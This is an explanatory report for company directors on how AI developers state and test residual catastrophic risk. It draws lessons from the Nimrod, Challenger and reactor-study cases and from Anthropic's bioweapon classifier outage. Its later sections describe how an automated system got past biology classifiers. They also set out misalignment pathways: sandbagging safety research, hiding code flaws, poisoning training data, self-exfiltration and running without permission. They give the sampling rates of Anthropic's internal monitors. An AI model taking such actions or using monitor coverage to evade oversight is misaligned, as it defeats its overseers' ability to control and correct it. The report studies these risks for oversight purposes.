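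In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it treated the system as High and turned on the matching safeguards, including monitors that check conversations for dangerous biology.

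Both companies had previously relied on an argument from inability, that the model can't give this kind of help. When that argument failed, the risk became unresolved. The safeguards changed its status to compensated, because a filter can block a dangerous answer whether or not the model can produce one. Neither company could determine whether its model had the capability, but the safeguards meant they didn't have to do so before launch.

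The two statements describe the same ignorance but could give directors different impressions. "We can't rule it out" makes clear that the company lacks an argument for safety, while "We have no definitive evidence that it could" sounds like good news. Neither statement included a deadline for settling the question. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, so the precaution had become routine within a month.

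In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) describes its most powerful models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards, once a precaution in case the models had this capability, are now the main defense against it. An entry that says "compensated, pending better capability tests" would therefore be out of date. The missing argument now concerns whether determined people can get past the safeguards.

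Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but the roadmap adds that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, who keep adapting. The roadmap also shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past its biological classifiers. It then gave an automated system the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of them and tied in the other, and it needed one or two days where the humans had taken weeks or months. An effectiveness figure based on the human attempts alone would have been too high.

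Anthropic retrained the classifier for its Fable 5 model to block fewer harmless biology questions, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company checked that the new version still generally catches harmful content, but miss rates measured on the old version no longer apply.

### How much risk a safeguard removes

Suppose a safeguard misses 10 percent of dangerous attempts. If the company adds a second one that also misses 10 percent, and the two fail independently, only 1 percent of dangerous attempts will get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

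Safeguards rarely fail independently. Two classifiers may have learned from the same examples, or neither may have seen much text in the attacker's language. Suppose a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats both. Those shared misses make up 2 percent of all attempts. Each safeguard also misses 8 percent for reasons of its own, and these coincide about 0.64 percent of the time (0.08 × 0.08). Together the safeguards miss about 2.6 percent, which is more than two and a half times the figure for independent failures. For a miss rate q and a shared fraction β, the formula is approximately:

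both miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Nuclear engineers call β the beta factor and estimate it from decades of equipment records. The table extends the calculation to more safeguards, assuming that the shared cause defeats all of them.

| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
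| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The third and fourth safeguards barely lower the total, because it can't fall below the 2 percent that share a cause. A director who hears that a product has four layers of defense should ask what could defeat all four.

AI developers have no long failure records from which to estimate β, but they can measure the combined miss rate directly by running the same attacks against both safeguards. Testing each safeguard separately would not show how often both miss the same attack. If each safeguard misses 100 of the same 1,000 attacks and the misses are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 26 do, the safeguards share weaknesses, which testers can identify by reading those 26 attacks.

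A safeguard's time out of service matters at least as much as its miss rate. A safeguard that misses 10 percent of attempts while running and all of them while off will miss about 17.5 percent over a year if it is off for one month (11/12 × 0.1 + 1/12 × 1). Halving the miss rate to 5 percent without fixing the outage would lower the total only to about 13 percent, whereas preventing the outage would lower it to 10 percent. An outage adds more misses when the safeguard is otherwise better. One with a 1 percent miss rate would miss more than 9 percent over the same year.

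Outages can also have a common cause. Two independent safeguards might each miss 10 percent of attempts when running and be off for one month a year. If the outages fall in different months, 2.5 percent of attempts over the year get past both safeguards. If one switch turns both off in the same month, 9.25 percent do. The safeguards, their test results and their total hours of service are the same in both cases.

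These figures hold only if attempts arrive evenly and nobody reacts to failure. An attacker who discovers an outage will make all their attempts during it. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, so the company should say whether its miss rate is per request or per attacker, and whether it bans people after a failed attempt.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not covered one route to its models. Contractors hired through outside vendors use this route to talk to the models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers ran on none of this traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most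 of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that exempted the traffic from blocking. It also turned off logging, so nothing the classifiers might have flagged reached a reviewer.

An exemption can be reasonable. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed different safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, provided Anthropic controlled who had access and monitored what they did. On the feedback platforms, both conditions were weak or missing. Vendors did the vetting, and many couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have been hired.

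Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed four safeguards for its ASL-3 models: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, which rewards people who report weaknesses. On this route, one setting had disabled the classifiers and kept their flags from reaching later review, while the access controls depended on the vendors' hiring. A bug bounty mostly tests classifiers that are running. Multiplying the four safeguards' miss rates would have given a very low combined rate that was wrong for all 50,000 people.

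The published accounts don't explain how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider told the company about a separate failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. The tip may have prompted a wider check, but that is a guess. The classifiers' records couldn't have revealed the gap, because the setting had turned them off.

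The absence of flags could have been a clue, because a count by platform would have shown zero every month on platforms where people were deliberately trying to provoke dangerous answers. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or more than 100 a month. Sonnet 5 was a different detector, so the original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer. A simpler precaution than counting flags is to send a harmless test message through every route each day that should trigger the classifier, and to alert staff when it doesn't.

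Of the 1,197 transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that length matters because serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks.

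This is decent evidence, but it has limits. Even if 30 random transcripts show no misuse, up to about a tenth of the group they came from could still contain it. Short conversations are also less reassuring if one contractor could come back every day, and a careful person would have asked questions that no detector flags. As under the payment-card rule, a review afterward can show whether harm was likely, but it can't compensate for a filter that should have been on during those months.

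In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It has since raised that rating to "low" and acknowledged that the February report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The review found no clear misuse, so the higher rating probably reflects the gap itself and the chance of others like it. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it think similar problems were more likely.

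In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that if somebody told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than through them. Tests of a classifier measure only how often people get through it, so a company needs a separate list of every route to the model, with evidence that the classifier runs on each. Outside testing in 2026 also found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

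### What to tell the board about each measure

Anthropic's policy now requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, including temporary ones. It can do this in its next risk report, and those come out every three to six months. A board that relies on a safeguard should ask to hear about an outage within days. It should also get a short entry for each compensating measure, like this one for the chat website:

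| What directors need | Entry for the review of account histories |
|---|---|
| Gap it covers | The company has no argument that the filter stops a novice who splits up a weapons project. |
| Tested effectiveness | In January, reviewers missed 5 of 50 planted accounts. The miss rate is 10 percent and could be as high as 20. All the planted accounts were in English. |
| Uptime and coverage | Reviewers had complete records for 83 of the past 90 days. If they missed every attempt on the other 7, the miss rate for the quarter was about 17 percent. The reviews don't cover 40 exempt business accounts. |
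| Shared dependencies | The filter and the reviewers both rely on one logging system. When it fails, the filter stops sending alerts and the reviewers have nothing to read. |
| Expiry | March 31. If the company hasn't repeated the test by then, with accounts in other languages, it will close the website to new users. |

The 40 exempt accounts need their own entry, which is unresolved if nobody has vetted those customers.

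If management objects that a fixed expiry date could force it to restrict a product that is probably fine, the board can extend the date. It should record that decision, and make it only after seeing the latest test results and the reason the argument is still missing. If the board has renewed the same measure four times, the directors can ask for a safety case that treats it as permanent.

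## How past residual-risk figures misled the people who relied on them

A board entry is useful only if the directors can still see its gaps when it reaches them. People responsible for aircraft, spacecraft, reactors and banks have relied on risk figures with weaknesses that someone below them knew about or could have found. Later inquiries show how the reports came to omit those weaknesses.

### A safety case with 40 percent of its hazards open

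On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably overflowed during midair refueling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a recent safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, examined how it had missed the danger.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. The customer, a project team at the ministry, did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards carried both labels, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, so the two figures don't add up to 70 percent. Both come from his executive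 summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer, the ministry, the impression that it had finished the task and the ministry could sign it off. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open, many of them with only a vague note that "further work" was needed. The ministry's team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

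The ministry's team then had to rate the hazards that BAE had left open. It rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave calls manifestly inadequate. In the terms used for the chat website, the team moved H73 from unresolved to argued without adequate evidence. Anyone comparing the register before and after would have seen fewer open hazards and might have taken this for progress.

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption was enough to turn the safety case into paperwork, without anyone inventing test results. In November 2004 a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a warning. He believed that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*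 (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologized.

Telling the customer that 40 percent of the hazards were open would surely have stopped the sign-off that afternoon, but the customer also needed to know which hazards were open and the worst that each could do. If BAE had closed every hazard except H73, it could truthfully have reported a tiny open share, and the aircraft would have been just as likely to catch fire.

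Haddon-Cave also criticized safety audits for checking process rather than substance, as an earlier inquiry into a rail crash had done. An auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod project had a hazard log, an independent adviser and a signed handover. The White House accord's test of whether controls are "operating as intended" could have a similar weakness if auditors interpret it narrowly.

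He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would write them to manage risks instead of assuming safety. He also endorsed advice from two specialists at the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed. He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used.

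### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

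He found a similar spread for the shuttle's main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger's last flight:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

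The table shows that the manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's own engineers at Marshall, so the split wasn't simply between honest engineers and optimistic managers. But the Marshall engineers reported to NASA's management, and the estimated risk fell by a factor of more than 300 between those engineers and management.

Some of the low risk figures seem to have begun as requirements. A 1985 NASA safety analysis stated that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The launch range's safety official had instead used flight records, which showed 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special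 care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

Past flights couldn't support management's figure of 1 in 100,000 either. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 12 percent. If management's figure had been right, those flights should also have been uneventful, but engineers had repeatedly found O-rings eroded by hot gas.

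NASA officials treated this damage as evidence of safety. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the O-ring's radius, and in an experiment the ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. An engineer would say the design had failed, because the beam wasn't meant to crack at all.

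The definition of failure also shifted. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in the shuttle's engines cracked, some people at NASA proposed counting only blades that broke completely, and under that definition no engine had ever failed. A director who sees "no failures" for several quarters should check that the definition has not changed during that time.

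Feynman's own engine estimate allowed for problems nobody had found yet. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, equal to 500 missions by one engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that at least one more unexpected problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds, which works out to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, and then added the known problems that engineers hadn't solved. An AI company could make a similar estimate from the dates on which it discovered new ways past a filter.

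Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to protect its funding by assuring the government of its success, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. A board would be misled either way. The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011 and lost two crews, a rate of about one loss per 68 missions.

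Feynman did praise how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each release the way a demanding customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they considered them unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its missing uncertainty

In 1972 the US government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead the first full estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. The resulting report, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), took three years and cost about four million dollars. It put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, it estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteorite killing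 that many. Its executive summary gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction.

Critics in Congress were uneasy about the study, particularly its summary, and the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made its estimates too high, and it had treated common causes of failure inadequately, which probably made them too low. But the group was sure that a factor of 5 was too small a margin of error. The study's team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

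The reviewers were most annoyed by the study's calculation of the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core, would all fail together. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together 1 time in a trillion. The study also assumed, alternatively, that in 1 percent of cases where one rod failed, all three would, which gives 1 in a million. It then took the geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product, and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The 1 in a trillion figure was absurd because it assumed that no single cause could disable three adjacent rods, and the geometric mean gave it as much weight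 as the other figure.

Understating uncertainty can also understate the risk. Some readers mistook the study's figures for averages, but they were medians, so the true value was as likely to be above each figure as below it. The study mostly used log-normal distributions, whose long tail of high values pulls the average above the median. If the median is 1 in 20,000 and the true value has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 5 of it, the average is about 1 in 12,400. If the factor is 30, the average is about 1 in 2,400, with the same median. Directors who see only a central estimate should ask whether it is a median or an average.

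Most readers saw only the executive summary. Lewis and colleagues said it described the report poorly and didn't emphasize the uncertainties enough, and that people had misused it in arguments about nuclear power. The full report's calculations were so hard to follow that it was little help to anyone who wanted to check.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Its chairman sent the decision to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also told its staff to distribute the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement attached. A company could adopt the same rule for its risk figures and require any slide that shows one to include its range and the main objections to it.

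Parts of the industry thought Lewis's group had been unfair. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the reactor safety study's average was most likely 12 times too high, which meant the study had erred on the side of caution. But it agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty, finding its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

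### Value at risk before 2008

Large banks used to summarize their trading risk for directors and regulators in one figure, value at risk. A one-day value at risk of $50 million at 99 percent confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only 1 trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The figure doesn't show how much the bank could lose on those days. It would be the same whether the most the bank could lose was $60 million or $6 billion.

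Banks usually calculated their value-at-risk figures from recent price movements, which had been mild before 2007. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If those markets had followed a bell curve, even one such day would not have been expected in the lifetime of the universe. The model was wrong, and the 99 percent confidence level had never accounted for that possibility.

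UBS lost about $18.7 billion on US mortgage investments in 2007 and explained how in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008). Its traders held large amounts of mortgage securities that were supposed to be very safe. On some of them, the bank had bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses, because it expected from past prices that losses would never go further. UBS's risk systems treated these positions as fully hedged and recorded their value at risk as zero. Some internal risk reports omitted the holdings.

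An AI company would do the equivalent if it marked a risk as compensated and then left it out of the total. The chat website's account reviews miss at least 10 percent of planted attempts, so the total should include the risk that remains after those reviews, with a note of what the company could lose if the reviews failed completely.

### Failure rates that testing can't establish

Even an honest team is also limited in what it can claim about rare failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule for clean test records, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

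Butler and Finelli also examined the usual ways around the problem. A team can extrapolate from the rate at which it finds and fixes bugs, but that also takes impossibly long for such low failure rates. It can have several groups write the program separately and let the versions vote, which works very well if the versions fail independently. In experiments, however, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. To show that two versions almost never fail together, the team would have to test for joint failures at the same low rate it couldn't test for in a single program.

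Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run millions of test conversations in a day. For a narrow claim about a filter, they might be able to demonstrate failure rates that were too low to confirm by testing in 1993. But they lose much of this advantage whenever they retrain the model, and a failure that emerges only after a month of contact with one user still takes a month to test. If a company reports a catastrophic risk of one in a billion, the figure must come mostly from an argument rather than testing, and directors should ask to see that argument.

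### Risk matrices

Many boards see color-coded ratings from a risk matrix instead of probabilities. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

A company might use a risk matrix in which a likelihood is "low" if it is under 1 in 1,000 a year and "medium" if it is somewhat higher, and all incidents with 10 to 1,000 casualties fall in one severity band. Suppose risk A has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 1,000 and would cause 12 casualties, while risk B has a yearly chance of 0.9 in 1,000 and would cause 900. The company would rate A medium and B low, even though B would cause about 60 times as many casualties a year on average (0.81 compared with 0.013).

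Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, under 10 percent in some cases. They do worst when the more severe events are also the less likely ones, and can then be worse than choosing at random. The risks that most worry frontier AI developers probably follow this pattern.

The choice of band can also determine whether anyone acts. Army Technology reports that the leader of the Nimrod project team said the chance of an explosion in that part of the aircraft was graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. A matrix is still a convenient way to lay out a long list of risks, but a board that uses one should also see the estimated range for every risk in the most severe row, whatever its color.

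### Questions for directors

The same few faults recur across these cases, and each suggests a question that a director could ask without any technical training.

| Fault | Where it happened | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The figure depends on an unstated model | UBS counted partly protected positions as fully hedged | What must be true for this figure to hold, and what would it be otherwise? |
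| Scenarios are missing | Banks relied on price histories without a crash like the one that came | What does this figure leave out, and who outside the team has looked? |
| The calculation assumes independence | The reactor study's low figure for three control rods | What could make these fail together, and has anyone tested them together? |
| A status label hides open work | The Nimrod team rated H73 "Tolerable" | What new evidence changed this rating, and what work is still open? |
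| A target appears as a finding | NASA wrote that success was "necessarily" close to certain | Did somebody estimate this, or is it the figure we need? |

Direct questions are useful partly because they make it harder to mislead by implication. BAE's staff could let the customer believe the work was complete, but if somebody had asked how many hazards were still open, the staff would have had to give the number or lie.

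A board can also easily repeat Feynman's comparison by asking the engineers, the executives and an outside evaluator to write down their estimates before seeing each other's. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, as NASA's did, the directors will learn more from seeing them separately than from an average. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all three may have read the same safety case.

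### The costs of refusing numbers

Despite these cases, the history of the reactor study suggests that boards can still benefit from figures. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, worried in 1972 about attempting such a study before anyone knew how, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study's overall figure proved unreliable, but while producing it, the team found that a faulty arrangement of valves was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with the problem.

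The team also found that small leaks of cooling water, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, while regulators worried mainly about the sudden break of a large pipe. The regulators publicized the study's least reliable result and made too little use of this better one. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding. On March 28, 1979, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a stuck valve. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

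Refusing to use numbers didn't help NASA either. In the 1985 analysis, the agency defended its preference for "engineering judgment" over numerical probabilities in human spaceflight. That preference left managers free to dismiss the failure record of earlier rockets and made it harder to notice how much managers and engineers disagreed about the risk.

Where data were poor, Lewis and colleagues preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number, provided the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. Where even bounds were impossible, they recommended that analysts state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify". They also wanted the commission to use the study's methods more, especially for ranking risks. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the methods could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below what experience alone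 could show.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to build AI risk models that resemble the reactor study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a specific scenario into factors that people can estimate, then estimates the harm without AI. Experts then judge how an AI model with a given score on a capability test would change each factor, and software combines the results.

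A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack. The factors include the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. In an invented example, 100 groups each attack 5 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises the attacks to 8 a year per group and the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $24 million.

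This format avoids several of the old faults. Each assumption has its own line, so a critic can dispute the 3 percent without rejecting the whole model. The estimate without AI is separate, and anyone can compare it with real crime figures. The inputs are ranges, and the software samples them at random many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a range for the total.

That last step can still introduce an assumption of independence. Suppose each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 4. If the same experts were too optimistic about all four, the product could be off by a factor of 16. A simulation that draws each factor separately will produce the narrower range, much as the reactor study did.

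The estimates also come largely from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts, so their precision doesn't show that they are accurate. The nine scenarios don't cover the total risk of cyberattack, let alone of AI. Cybench, one of the tests behind the cyberattack estimates, is now so easy that it can't distinguish the strongest models from one another.

For now, such models are probably more useful for comparisons than for totals. In 1979, the nuclear commission told its staff to use the reactor study's estimates the same way. If the experts put the damage from each attack three times too high, the totals of $10 million and $24 million are both wrong, but AI still multiplies the harm by 2.4. The comparison is wrong if the mistake is in the estimate of what AI changes, so a board should ask outsiders to check that estimate first.

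## Anthropic's risk reports and what outside reviewers disputed

Anthropic mostly states residual risk in words rather than numbers. Since October 2025 it has rated the most serious dangers from its models "very low" or "low" and published long reports explaining why. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of these reports. The reports and reviews are the fullest public record of a frontier developer stating its residual risk, and they give a good idea of how much a board could learn from the rating alone.

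### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began writing these reports as it became harder to show what its models couldn't do. Its policy required a detailed case about misalignment once a model reached a set threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. It had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, even those below the threshold. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

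*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use in summer 2025 as a practice exercise. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* covered Opus 4.6. The *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that only selected customers could use. The August 2026 edition of the *Risk Report* covered Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, and an unreleased system called Model 2.

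| Date | Main models covered | Rating of sabotage or misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

These ratings concern misbehavior serious enough to raise the chance of a global catastrophe by about half, for example from 2 percent to 3 percent. They don't measure how often the models misbehave in general, though Anthropic readily admits that the models do misbehave.

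In April Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and said its own monitoring had improved. It still rated the risk higher than before, because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision. Anthropic separately assessed whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed, so a better-aligned model could still pose more risk. For example, if a new model is half as likely to try but five times as likely to succeed, the risk is two and a half times as high.

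Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

The scope of the ratings changed too. In February Anthropic counted "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as one way a model could cause this kind of harm, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes". It also assessed six pathways to harm instead of eight, because Mythos Preview wasn't on general release. A director who compares the two "very low" ratings is therefore comparing slightly different risks.

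### How Anthropic divided the risk in August

In August Anthropic considered the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behavior by its models, after safeguards. It divided the total into three parts:

total risk = risk through eight covered pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The covered pathways fall into four pairs. A model could:

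- do safety research badly on purpose, either generally or on chosen projects;
- help future misaligned models, by hiding flaws in code or by poisoning their training data;
- escape control, by copying itself out of the company or by running without permission inside it;
- undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

Deliberately engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI has planted in a model. Anthropic treats everything else as emerging by accident.

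It then split the covered part according to what it knows. Known misalignment includes habits that staff have already seen, such as breaking rules to finish a difficult task. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, which means it would appear in so many situations that training or testing ought to reveal it. Or it could be context-dependent and appear only under narrow conditions. The risk from each kind has three factors:

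risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

thezvi observes that these equations are true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure the factors. They do let a critic dispute one factor without rejecting the others. Anthropic fills them in with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which nobody can multiply, but a reader can at least check whether any are missing.

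### Sorting the August claims

Anthropic supports the factors with numbered claims. It doesn't sort them into argued, compensated and unresolved, but the tests used for the chat website would give roughly this result:

| Part of the risk | Anthropic's judgment | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low (Claim 2) | Argued, except for an incident that Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed |
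| Probability of unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Argued, if models can't hide it |
| Harm if pervasive misalignment exists | No estimate | Unresolved |
| Safeguards against pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to limit the harm (Claim 6) | Unresolved |
| Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 (Claim 4) | Unresolved, with some evidence that it is low |
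| Safeguards against known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely to limit the harm (Claim 5) | Compensated where monitoring is good, unresolved elsewhere |
| Harm through other pathways | Low, because the list of threats is sufficient (Claim 7) | Unresolved |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Low (Claim 8) | Argued, on limited evidence |

Claim 3 has the most support. Anthropic gives four reasons to think its models have no hidden, pervasive misalignment. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and, separately, on its testing of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments in training misaligned models on purpose and, separately, on its review of the training process. Anthropic concludes from these four judgments that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

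That step is reasonable if the four reasons are independent. Suppose they leave doubts of 10, 10, 30 and 30 percent, which multiply to about 0.1 percent. But if a single mistake could undermine all four reasons, the remaining doubt could be as high as 10 percent.

The August claims don't estimate how much harm pervasive misalignment would do, so the low rating for this part depends almost entirely on such misalignment being improbable. A safeguard can compensate for doubt about a claim only if it would still work when that claim is false. The safeguard in Claim 6 probably wouldn't, so it adds little protection. thezvi objects that if pervasive misalignment exists, the company has failed to detect it and so has probably failed to limit it.

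Claim 5 depends on monitoring. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would have to try many times, that monitors would cover many of the attempts and catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. How many attempts it takes before one is caught depends on how much traffic the monitors check. The security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, lists the sampling rates. One monitor checks all the written reasoning from common agent software. Another, which is also given the instructions the model received, checks 25 percent of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools.

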